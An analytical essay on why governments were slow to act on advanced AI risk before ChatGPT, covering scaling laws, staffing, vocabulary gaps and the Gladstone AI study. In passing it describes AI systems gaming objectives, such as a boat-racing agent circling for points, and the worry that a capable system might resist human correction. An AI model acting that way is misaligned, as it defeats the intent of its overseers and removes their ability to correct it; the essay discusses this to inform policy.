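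Howell (2024) argued in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that AI differs from the usual case, in which a regulated company knows more than its regulator, because the company's own staff are still finding out what they have made. An official who visited OpenAI in September 2022 would have seen a better model than any on sale, but the staff there had only begun to test it.

### Interpretation: reading a scaling law as a forecast

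Much of the insiders' confidence came from a paper that anybody could download. Besides their curve for model size, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar one that links loss, the score for how badly a model predicts text, to computing power. If a developer has enough data and chooses the size of the model well, the loss is proportional to the computing power raised to the power of −0.050. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by:

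10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89

This is a fall of about 11 per cent. In the units the researchers used, a model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability of about 5 per cent. The table shows the effect of three tenfold increases on this model.

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 3.00 | 5.0% |
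| 10 × | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 × | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 × | 2.12 | 12.0% |

An official could reasonably have found this unimpressive, since a thousand times the computing power made the model a bit more than twice as good at guessing the next piece of text. The regularity of the improvement excited insiders. The relation held over a hundred-million-fold range of computing power, so a laboratory could take the next step with a larger budget rather than a new idea, and could estimate the improvement before it spent the money.

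Budgets also had room to grow. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, and noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had cost $5 billion. A company could spend $1 billion on one model, a hundred times the upper estimate, and still spend only a fifth of what the collider cost. Anyone who believed that lower loss would keep bringing new skills, as it had with GPT-3, had reason to expect several more large advances within a few years.

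That belief went beyond what anybody had measured. Ganguli and colleagues showed that a model's overall loss improves smoothly as the model grows, while a particular skill can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The researchers compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on a given day.

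A reader could reasonably conclude from the graph's jump in arithmetic that the next model would bring more surprises, some of them dangerous, or that the scaling law was useless to a government because it could not predict whether or when a model would help somebody make a pathogen. In August 2021 Clark and Whittlestone wrote that scaling laws offered a rough idea of what future systems would be able to do. In February 2022 the Anthropic paper, which Clark also co-wrote, stressed instead that developers could not foresee specific abilities.

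With some technical training, an official could have understood the curve and checked the arithmetic. To treat the curve as a warning, she also had to be willing to extrapolate from loss to abilities that no model had yet shown, and technically skilled people disagreed about whether to do so.

### People: pay, hiring and trust

Governments also had few people who could do this reading, and the American government competed badly for them. The main federal pay scale was capped at $176,300 a year in 2022. OpenAI paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a vacancy. According to a later edition of Stanford's AI Index, about 65 per cent of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2021 went into industry, and fewer than 1 per cent went into government.

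Congress once employed its own technical analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. The office produced about 750 reports and other studies. The Republican majority elected in 1994 ended its funding to save money, and it closed in September 1995, when it had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, created a science and technology team that took over part of the work.

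People who regret the closure often blame it for Congress's poor understanding of technology, but it probably explains less about the slow response to advanced AI risk. The office advised Congress, so its absence cannot explain what the White House or the Pentagon did. The British and European Parliaments kept similar offices throughout, and neither Britain nor the EU had a team working on advanced AI risk when ChatGPT appeared.

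Distrust between the technology industry and the military may have made matters worse. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work in April 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Defence officials worried for years that the best AI engineers would refuse to work with them.

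However, the quarrel was about weapons and surveillance, and it did not stop laboratories from talking to the government about AGI. The month Google withdrew, OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified about AGI to two House subcommittees. AI professionals were also less hostile than the protest suggested. In a 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

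Washington did lack people who understood AI, but the shortage was uneven. Besides Buchanan, the White House in 2021 hired Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either man could have explained a scaling law to the president's staff. An ordinary congressional office or regulator had nobody comparable. Low pay makes it hard to staff a large agency with AI researchers, but it's a weaker excuse for failing to find ten people.

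### What an official could have known on 1 September 2022

Suppose a science adviser in the Commerce Department set aside a week in late August 2022 to find out where language models were heading. She had no security clearance and no friends at OpenAI.

She could have started by using a language model. OpenAI had removed the waiting list for its paid service in November 2021, and since the spring of 2022 it had sold access to models that it later classed as GPT-3.5, for a few cents a page. She could also have downloaded BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3, which an international group of researchers had trained on a French public supercomputer and released for free in July 2022. She could have read in Ganguli and colleagues' paper that at least eight other organisations or partnerships, in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea, had announced models as large as GPT-3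 or larger.

She could also have checked whether progress was faster than people expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. They expected it to solve 12.7 per cent of them. In July 2022 Steinhardt reported that a Google model had solved 50.3 per cent.

| Her question | What she could find in public | What only insiders knew |
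|---|---|---|
| How good is the best model? | Paid access to GPT-3.5; published scores for Google's PaLM | GPT-4 existed and was much better |
| Will the next one improve? | Scaling laws for loss; two years of rising scores | OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, and how accurate they had been |
| How was it built? | Size and training details for GPT-3, PaLM and BLOOM | GPT-4's size, data and computing power |
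| When will the public get it? | Nothing reliable | OpenAI's deployment plan |
| What dangerous things can it do? | Research on disinformation, bias and unsafe code | Early test results, and not many of them |

The MMLU scores give a rough idea of how much the missing column mattered. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020, DeepMind's Gopher 60 per cent in December 2021, and PaLM about 69 per cent in April 2022. The published record rose by 25 points in two years, and GPT-4's 86.4 per cent was another 17 points above it. An adviser who extended the public trend might have expected a score like GPT-4's sometime in 2023, but could not have known that a company already had the model.

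Secrecy thus hid the timing of the next advance much more than its direction. Not knowing the timing still seriously hampered planning. An official who expects a new kind of product in a year or two will write a memorandum, while one who knows that it exists and will soon go on sale may ask for a meeting. But the adviser could have used public information alone to justify a small team to follow the subject.

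### The remedy that Whittlestone and Clark proposed

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do something like this adviser's week of work continuously, and with better tools. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to catch changes. Their proposal amounts to five steps:

1. Choose a policy question that a particular office wants answered. They thought a measurement body could easily fail by producing information that no part of government used.
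2. Find a way to measure the answer, or pay researchers to create one. Their model was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
3. Repeat the measurement, and track what goes into AI progress as well, including research papers, data, money and computing power.
4. Use the results as an early warning. For language models, they suggested watching where developers were using large amounts of computing power, since this would show who was likely to build highly capable systems.
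5. Begin with small pilot projects inside existing agencies, then expand to a permanent team or even a new department. Universities and companies could do some of the work, but the government should set the aims and keep the core data.

They also predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would release systems that surprised policymakers, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. Meanwhile, private interests would pay for measurements that suited themselves.

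The proposal was modest by later standards and would have done little about GPT-4. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could. They left some room for companies to share confidential information about emerging security threats, but did not propose requiring it. Their main method for estimating computing power was to read published papers. OpenAI published no paper on GPT-4 until the day of its release, and even then it withheld how much computing power it had used, citing competition and safety. A monitoring team could have spotted the training run only in some other way, such as by asking the companies that supplied the computers.

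Most of their eight suggested pilots also concerned bias, jobs, national competitiveness or harms from existing systems. The one closest to advanced AI risk would have tracked which organisations controlled the talent, data and computing power needed for AI progress. The selection may have been good politics, since an office can begin with problems it already recognises, but it also meant that a government could have adopted most of the list without learning much about the frontier laboratories.

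No government is publicly known to have built such a system before ChatGPT, although the idea had sympathetic readers, including some in authority. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the British government's AI Council, and Matt Clifford, who later helped organise Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, for their comments. The Commerce Department appointed Clark to its national AI advisory committee in April 2022. In January 2023, *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) again suggested ways for governments to use AI researchers' measurements.

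Later proposals asked companies for more information. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* was still setting out how the British government might monitor AI, and which gaps it was well placed to fill. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, suggested in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that laboratories voluntarily report the computing needs and tested abilities of some new models to the government before deployment. This would have covered the months when GPT-4 existed but had not been released. By August 2026 *The Closing Window* called for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for protection for whistleblowers. It warned that otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

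### How much secrecy explains

If officials were slow mainly because they could not see inside the laboratories, people with better access should have been more alarmed. Two members of the NSCAI were as close to the technology as anyone in Washington. Eric Horvitz was chief scientist at Microsoft, which had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, and another commissioner was head of AI at Google's cloud business. Six months after the licence deal, both signed a report that still placed breakthroughs in general AI decades away.

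Technical skill did not produce agreement either. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers who had recently published on language technology. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. On average, the researchers guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree. The case for scaling was therefore well known in the field, but most specialists found it too strong.

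The survey has weaknesses as a test of secrecy. About 5 per cent of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach responded, and 73 per cent of respondents worked in universities, so most could not see unreleased models either. The statement about scaling was also so extreme that a person could reject it and still expect very capable systems. In fact, 57 per cent of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. But the results rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that anyone who understood the published evidence would have reached the insiders' conclusion.

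Access may also have mattered because it made the evidence harder to dismiss. Gates had followed OpenAI's progress closely for years, yet his forecast for the biology exam was off by two years or more, and he didn't realize it until he watched the model take the exam. A demonstration that persuaded the co-founder of Microsoft might also have persuaded a national security adviser. In the autumn of 2022, officials lacked an experience that could make a known argument feel urgent, and for about seven months OpenAI decided who would have it.

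## The case that officials and AI researchers lacked a common language

Officials who had not seen GPT-4 had to judge advanced AI risk from what people told them, and the people who worried most used their own vocabulary. On this explanation, the warnings reached government, but officials could not recognise the problem as part of their work. Many of the people giving the warnings came to agree, and from 2020 onwards they rewrote their case in terms of accidents, reliability and national security. The changes they made show what they thought had gone wrong.

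### Why the original words failed

The vocabulary of advanced AI risk developed among a few researchers who wrote mostly for one another. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how online communities and research centres made its terms more standard after 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To readers of those discussions, "alignment" stood for an argument about machines, goals and power that an official who saw the word in a memorandum would not have known. Writers also kept adding new terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, on top of older terms such as "strong AI" and "transformative AI".

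Some of the words sounded like science fiction, even to computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *$20k in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, published in August 2022, quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg recalling that ten or twelve years earlier AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. It uses the quotation to show how far opinion had moved. The field's best-known illustration, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not help. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom picked a trivial goal to show that the danger does not depend on malice, but a minister hearing the story for the first time might remember the paperclips and miss that point.

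Other words already had a meaning in government. This could do more damage, because neither side would notice the misunderstanding:

- "Alignment" usually meant bringing agencies, budgets or allies into line with a strategy. To a diplomat, "non-aligned" countries were those that had joined neither bloc in the Cold War.
- "AGI" stood for adjusted gross income, a line on every American's tax return.
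- "Existential threat" was a common phrase for a very serious problem, and President Biden often applied it to climate change. Researchers meant human extinction, or a loss from which humanity could never recover.
- "Safety" suggested hazards in equipment. The Pentagon had kept a "system safety" standard for decades, which engineers used to find and reduce the dangers of aircraft, vehicles and weapons.

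The researchers' terms also did not correspond to any programme or budget. By 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had programmes on explaining the decisions of AI systems, defending them against deceptive inputs, and checking machines that continue to learn while in use. An official who cared about one of these subjects knew whom to call and roughly what the work cost. DARPA had no programme for alignment, so an official who understood the term would still have had to set one up before she could fund the work.

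Nearly all the evidence that officials and AI researchers lacked a common language comes from the people who tried to explain AI risk to officials. Few officials have said publicly that the vocabulary put them off, and an official who found the argument weak might have called it confusing to be polite.

### A comment in the commission's own terms

On 30 September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley sent the NSCAI a fifteen-page comment that shows how extensive the rewriting could be. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, had published a book a year earlier on how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

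The comment mentions misalignment once, in a paragraph on "complex systems failures" that covers AI in nuclear command systems, power stations, electrical grids and everyday devices connected to the internet. The three groups wrote that AI might fail through internal malfunctions, unexpected interactions with its surroundings or other systems, or "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals". An objective function is the mathematical score a system learns to improve. A reader new to the subject would have taken misalignment for another fault in the software that runs a power grid.

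AGI also gets one sentence, near the end of the fourth of five parts. The groups asked intelligence agencies to give emerging technologies more weight in long-range geopolitical forecasts. They added that AGI might arrive "in coming years or decades" and deserved particular attention, "given its tremendous risk and uncertainty". They did not explain the risk. Their footnote cites a magazine article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and no technical work. The groups were much more specific about climate change. They told the commissioners that of 79 military installations, 60 faced recurrent flooding, 48 faced possible drought and 43 faced possible wildfires.

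The most alarming material is in the footnotes. To support the mild remark that deploying AI too early "could compromise safety", the groups cited *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and cut back on precautions to win. The phrase "loss of control" appears only in the title of a cited report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and the word "existential" does not appear.

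The groups wrote far more about military dangers. They warned of "flash wars", the runaway escalation between automated systems that the commissioners later described. They asked for emergency communication lines with rival countries and for human oversight of any AI that controlled nuclear weapons. They also wrote that the Pentagon should put AI safety standards into its purchasing rules, reward staff who put safety ahead of speed, and test autonomous systems for "tail risks", unlikely failures with catastrophic results such as mass casualties.

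Unlike "solve alignment", most of the sixteen recommendations gave a particular body something to do. The groups also cared about these dangers in their own right, not only as a way to raise concerns about AGI. A reader who already knew the case for advanced AI risk could find its main parts in the comment: a system with the wrong goal, competition that reduces caution, and a catastrophe that better testing might have prevented. But the parts were pages apart, and the groups never joined them into an argument. A commissioner without that background would have seen a list of military engineering problems.

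### Safety as robustness, assurance and specification

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown took a more educational approach in a series of short briefs in 2021. In the opening overview, CSET sorted problems of AI safety into three categories:

- Robustness: the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions.
- Assurance: the people who operate the system can analyse and understand it.
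- Specification: the system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions.

A later brief from CSET described interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, as a means to assurance. DeepMind researchers had proposed this scheme in 2018. Even this simpler vocabulary changed. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from February 2022, used the labels robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

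Specification is the category closest to alignment. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, December 2021) explained it with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place, on time, with nothing broken. She cannot write that wish directly into the software, so she writes a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner called the wish the ideal specification, the formula the design specification and the robot's actual behaviour the revealed specification. Problems arise when the three differ.

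Rudner and Toner's examples needed no technical knowledge. In a boat-racing game, an AI system learned to earn the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour and setting itself on fire, without finishing the race. A hiring tool that Amazon trained on its own past recruits marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs. When managers want staff to learn something and require them to attend a yearly course, the staff sit through it and ignore it. Rudner and Toner told policymakers to ask, for any proposed use of machine learning, what the system's objective is and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage.

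This is an accurate account of the core of the alignment problem, and a busy official could have used it immediately. But it leaves out the step that makes alignment a catastrophic risk, which is that a more capable system might have a reason to prevent people from correcting it. In the examples, the system pursues the wrong goal, and people can eventually notice and correct it. Rudner and Toner did warn that specification problems "may begin to bite" as systems took on more complex tasks. Until research improved, they wrote, machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings".

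That is good advice for an agency deciding whether to buy a system, but it gave the agency no guidance on companies training general-purpose models. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no prescribed setting. Toner cannot have overlooked such models, since she had joined OpenAI's board three months before the brief appeared. The narrow scope was presumably chosen to suit what readers in government could use.

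Earlier in 2021, Arnold and Toner (2021) had chosen an even more familiar word, "accidents", in *AI Accidents*. They described modern machine learning as powerful but "profoundly fragile", and expected accidents to do more damage as it spread through cars, financial markets, hospitals and weapons. Governments know how to respond to accidents by collecting reports, sending investigators and revising standards.

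### Short arguments for busy people

In the spring of 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, offered $20,000 in prizes, with money from the FTX Future Fund, for short arguments that AI safety mattered. Entrants could write a paragraph or a single line of at most 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The organisers received more than 800 entries, and 29 volunteers helped to choose roughly the best tenth for publication.

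Entries posted under *$20k in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* show what people thought would persuade officials. In an entry marked for policymakers, one contestant recalled that experts had said computers would never beat the best players of chess and Go, then asked whether the reader would join the defeated champions in betting that AI safety was a problem for later. Another answered the charge that AI risk was science fiction by quoting I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. Good wrote in a 1966 paper on machines that could design better machines that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Others compared humanity to ants on a building site, or an AI catastrophe to a few poisoned pills in a pile of a hundred.

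Most of these entries described a catastrophe without explaining how AI would cause it, whereas CSET had explained how AI systems go wrong without discussing catastrophe. An official could ask a supplier Rudner and Toner's two questions, but she could not turn an analogy with ants into a question for anyone.

The competition could have supplied the period's best evidence on wording, because its organisers at the Center for AI Safety planned to test the arguments on each audience. They published no test results with the winning entries. When a reader asked them to rank the arguments by effectiveness, they replied that they did not have enough data to do so for the best 80 or so. Another reader objected that the contest paid people to be persuasive, and only on one side of the question. The organisers did require entries to be sound as well as effective, but an official might still have trusted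 a memorable line less after learning that it came from the contest.

### The Harris brothers' ladder

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two Canadian physicists who had run a mentoring company for data scientists, took the argument to officials in person. Jeremie did most of the talking, and much of his work was sending unsolicited emails to politicians and civil servants. On the SuperDataScience podcast of 12 April 2022, the host said Jeremie had briefed senior people in the US Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, the British Cabinet Office and the Canadian cabinet.

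Harris told the host that nobody could walk up to a serving minister and start with paperclips. Even if the minister believed it, he would then have to persuade other people. So the brothers began with dangers that officials already accepted and worked upwards:

1. They opened with malicious use, a subject that GPT-3 had made topical. A criminal might use a language model to write a million deceptive emails, each tailored to its victim.
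2. From there they moved to accidents, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended.
3. They then presented misalignment as a larger accident. Harris compared the paperclip machine to a factory on autopilot that makes a mistake.
4. Institutions that a government had set up for the first two dangers could later take on the third.

Edouard handled the technical side, including AI Tracker, a website that followed new models and the ways in which people might misuse them.

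Harris had a commercial reason to think that present-day risks were the right place to start. He said openly that companies and governments would pay for work on those risks, and that his firm could use the money to subsidise alignment research. He had also thought carefully about how his message could go wrong. The State Department's decision later in 2022 to commission a study shows that officials were willing to listen to this kind of pitch.

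### What the new words left out

| Researchers' term | Wording for officials | Who used it | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Specification | Rudner and Toner | A capable system might resist correction |
| Loss of control | Accident | Arnold and Toner; Harris | People recover from most accidents and learn from them, but might never regain control |
| Existential risk | Tail risk | Future of Life Institute and partners | Extinction, and the view of some researchers that it was not very unlikely |
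| AGI | An emerging technology for forecasters to watch | Future of Life Institute and partners | Named companies were already trying to build it |
| A race between developers | Haste in military deployment | Future of Life Institute and partners | The danger could arise during development, before any military bought a system |
| Catastrophic misuse | Phishing and fake news | Harris | Deaths on a very large scale |

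The most serious misunderstanding came from treating AI safety as reliability. CSET's brief on robustness calls for machine-learning systems that are "much more reliable", which was a fair demand in 2021, when altering a few pixels could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. But reliability tends to improve as a technology matures, so an official who thought of safety this way would expect the problem to shrink as models got better, and would see faster progress as part of the solution. Researchers who worried about loss of control expected the danger to grow, because a misaligned system does more harm the more capable it is.

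*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad meaning of "safety" that covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and argues for judging each on its merits. This is a good argument against reserving the word for extinction risk. But the broad definition does not ensure that officials attend to advanced AI, because an agency could meet it in full by spending its entire safety budget on testing hiring tools, without ever examining a frontier laboratory.

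National-security language carried a different danger, because telling a defence official that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten the country also gives him a reason to want it first. Harris told the podcast that if a briefer points to what another country is doing with AI, officials conclude that they must spend more and keep up, while alignment remains unsolved. His answer was to concentrate on threats that every government would want to stop, such as a lone criminal with a powerful language model. The three groups that wrote to the NSCAI likewise warned against letting the pursuit of technological advantage "drive reckless innovation". The organisers of the arguments competition were less careful, and used Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world as a sample of an effective one-liner.

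It is harder to show that such language did much harm before ChatGPT. The NSCAI's commissioners were set on competing with China whatever the safety researchers told them. At worst, careless briefings gave another argument to people who were already convinced.

### Whether translation changed anything

The NSCAI's draft and final reports offer a rough test of whether the three groups' comment persuaded the commissioners. They had the comment by the end of September 2020, but their January 2021 draft neither warned about AGI nor called for value-alignment research. Both appeared only in the final report that March. If the comment had persuaded the commissioners, the January draft should have reflected it, so the change probably had another cause. The commissioners also adopted a term from the researchers' vocabulary, which the comment had carefully avoided.

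Some of the other things the groups requested did happen. They had asked for a senior director on the National Security Council to coordinate work on AI, and in January 2021 the incoming Biden administration appointed one for technology and national security. The NSCAI itself recommended human control of nuclear weapons and talks with rivals about crises. But many people in Washington supported these ideas, and no public evidence shows that the groups' comment was decisive.

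The groups that made the request about AGI had complained that *Global Trends 2035*, a long-range forecast by the US National Intelligence Council, treated AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue. The next edition, *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, listed "runaway AI" among the existential risks that people might create, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Again, no public evidence connects this to the groups' comment. The listing does suggest that a subject tends to stay in the policy area where its advocates place it. The groups had presented AGI as a subject for forecasting, and the forecasters who mentioned it had no power over AI laboratories.

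Researchers did eventually describe AI safety in terms that a government agency could fund. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for a $20 million research programme on "safe learning-enabled systems", funded partly by Open Philanthropy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said the announcement followed a year of negotiation, so the talks began well before ChatGPT's release. The grants paid for research but did not give any official the job of monitoring the frontier laboratories.

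The language explanation fits Britain least well. The sentence on "non-aligned" AGI in its 2021 national strategy used almost exactly the terms a safety researcher would have used. Somebody in Whitehall understood those terms well enough to get them through drafting, yet no substantial team followed before ChatGPT. Officials also usually learn new terms quickly when the need is obvious. Because hospitals were filling up in the spring of 2020, ministers who had never studied epidemiology were explaining the reproduction number of the coronavirus at press conferences within weeks.

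Better wording could thus help an official to know about the risk, and perhaps to agree that it was serious, but there is little sign that it got anyone further than that before ChatGPT. Harris's ladder has a particular weakness, because an official can stop on any rung. For example, the head of a French think tank who briefs ministers' offices wrote in 2026 that a powerful new model had made his listeners more interested in cyberattacks, but that they had not moved on to loss of control.

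### A campaign without translation

ControlAI, a British advocacy group, later tried the opposite method. From late 2024 its staff briefed members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, focusing on the risk of extinction. They asked each politician to support a short statement that cited experts' warnings of extinction, described superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One of the group's policy advisers reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 legislators. Most had little knowledge of AI beyond occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. By December 2025 more than 100 legislators had signed the statement.

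These figures come from a group that wants to show that its method works, and a politician risks little by supporting a statement. The campaigners also had advantages that nobody had in 2021. Their listeners had used a chatbot, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. The campaign therefore cannot prove that plain speaking would have worked before ChatGPT, but it does weaken the assumption behind much of the earlier rewriting, that politicians would stop listening as soon as anybody mentioned extinction.

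Plain speaking had the same limit as translation, however. At the end of 2025 the British government had still not introduced a bill with the binding rules the statement demanded. More than 100 legislators had accepted the argument in its strongest form, but most of them sat on the back benches or in the House of Lords, and their signatures did not make any department responsible for the risk.

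## The case that no office was responsible

According to the institutional explanation, officials in 2021 and 2022 repeatedly heard clear warnings about advanced AI and believed them, but could not act because no office was responsible for the risk and no official stood to gain by taking it on.

American agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress approved, so an energy official who worried about language models could not use a reactor budget to study them. She also had little incentive to try, because her superiors would blame her if she neglected her own work for a danger that never arrived, and nobody would know if she helped prevent a catastrophe. Elected politicians also have little incentive to prevent disasters. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on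 preparation, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

### Gladstone's search for a responsible office

The best-documented case is Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who began their briefings with phishing and worked up to misalignment. Jeremie told VentureBeat that GPT-2 had first made them uneasy in 2019, and that GPT-3 showed them how far models had come and how fast they were improving. They checked this view with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories, left the AI company they had founded, and began briefing American officials in 2021. In *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 GZERO interview, Jeremie said their audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to "working-level action officers".

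The brothers said that officials at many of the earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but told them that a different team or department was responsible (TIME, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, 11 March 2024). Jeremie told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, policymakers consistently took the subject seriously but did not know what to do about it.

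The brothers' partner was Mark Beall, who had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Arizona State University's *Mark Beall*. Their company, Gladstone AI, dates from 7 October 2021 and registered for federal contracts and grants eight days later, according to *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government awards. The Harrises told TIME that late in 2021 they finally found a part of the government responsible for such risks, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Jeremie and Beall briefed its staff.

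The U.S. State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) invited bids on 26 October 2022. It offered up to $250,000 for one assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, "particularly during research and development (R&D) stages". Bidders had to cover both deliberate and accidental harm, "including misalignment". This was an unusually direct request for the time, because the bureau used the researchers' own word and asked about danger while a laboratory was still building the system.

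The date of the award is less certain. TIME, citing public records, reported that the department commissioned the work in November 2022, but applications closed on 28 November, which would have left two days to choose a winner. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in the finished report, *Defense in Depth*, that they had developed their plan over thirteen months. The report is dated 26 February 2024, so the work would have begun in late January 2023. HigherGov lists the company's most recent award, which it does not name, under 11 January 2023. The bureau therefore probably chose Gladstone after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, though it had decided to pay for a study and closed bidding before then.

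### Why a nonproliferation bureau could act

According to TIME, teams at the bureau already had a mandate to work with other agencies on risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A warning that a new technology might help a small group kill a great many people fell within their normal work.

It also had money it could spend on something new. The study came from the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which dates from 1994. The U.S. State Department's *Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund* describes the fund's purpose as rapid response to high-priority opportunities that are "unanticipated or unusually difficult". The fund's founding law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Nonproliferation and disarmament fund*, names nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, so AI was not an obvious fit. But officials could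 reasonably treat a study of how AI might spread these weapons as nonproliferation work, and they did not have to ask Congress for a new programme.

Another office in the bureau had already budgeted for work on emerging technologies. The U.S. State Department's *FY22 Countering the People's Republic of China Military Civil Fusion (MCF) Strategy*, with a deadline of 31 January 2022, offered $12 million for projects on China's use of civilian technology for its military and on emerging technologies that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The AI study cost about 2% as much. An official who wanted to explore a doubtful subject could defend such a small study more easily than a new department.

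Nonproliferation staff were also used to working on harms that had not happened. Their job included keeping nuclear material away from terrorists to prevent an attack that had never occurred, whereas a consumer regulator usually begins with a complaint about a product that has already misled or hurt somebody. The lack of a dangerous AI system in 2022 was therefore a weaker objection to working on AI risk in nonproliferation offices than in most others.

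Even so, the bureau had not accepted responsibility for advanced AI, although its mandate was the closest of any office in Washington. It had paid $250,000 for the study, which TIME reported was meant to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

### The report and its aftermath

Gladstone argued that the government needed many more bodies responsible for AI risk. Harris and colleagues set out five "lines of effort", most of which would make a new or enlarged organisation responsible for part of the risk.

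| Proposed body | Its job | Who would set it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | Follow advanced AI and keep the government's knowledge up to date | Executive branch |
| AI Safety Task Force | Coordinate interim safeguards across agencies | Executive branch |
| Interagency working groups | Work on each part of the plan | US government |
| Frontier AI Systems Administration | Write rules and license the development of advanced AI | Congress |
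| International AI Agency | Check that countries keep to agreed safeguards | The United States with other governments |

Harris and colleagues allowed that existing offices could take on some of these jobs. The powers they proposed were much more controversial. TIME reported that they wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and wanted the authorities to consider outlawing publishing the inner workings of powerful models, possibly with jail terms. Greg Allen, an AI policy researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban.

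The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list, but its later funding offers give some indication. On 1 April 2024, five weeks after the report's date, the same fund offered $2 million in the U.S. State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024). Later that year, it offered $4 million in the U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* for work on AI models that help scientists design molecules. By June 2026 the fund belonged to a successor bureau, which was advertising the molecular programme again.

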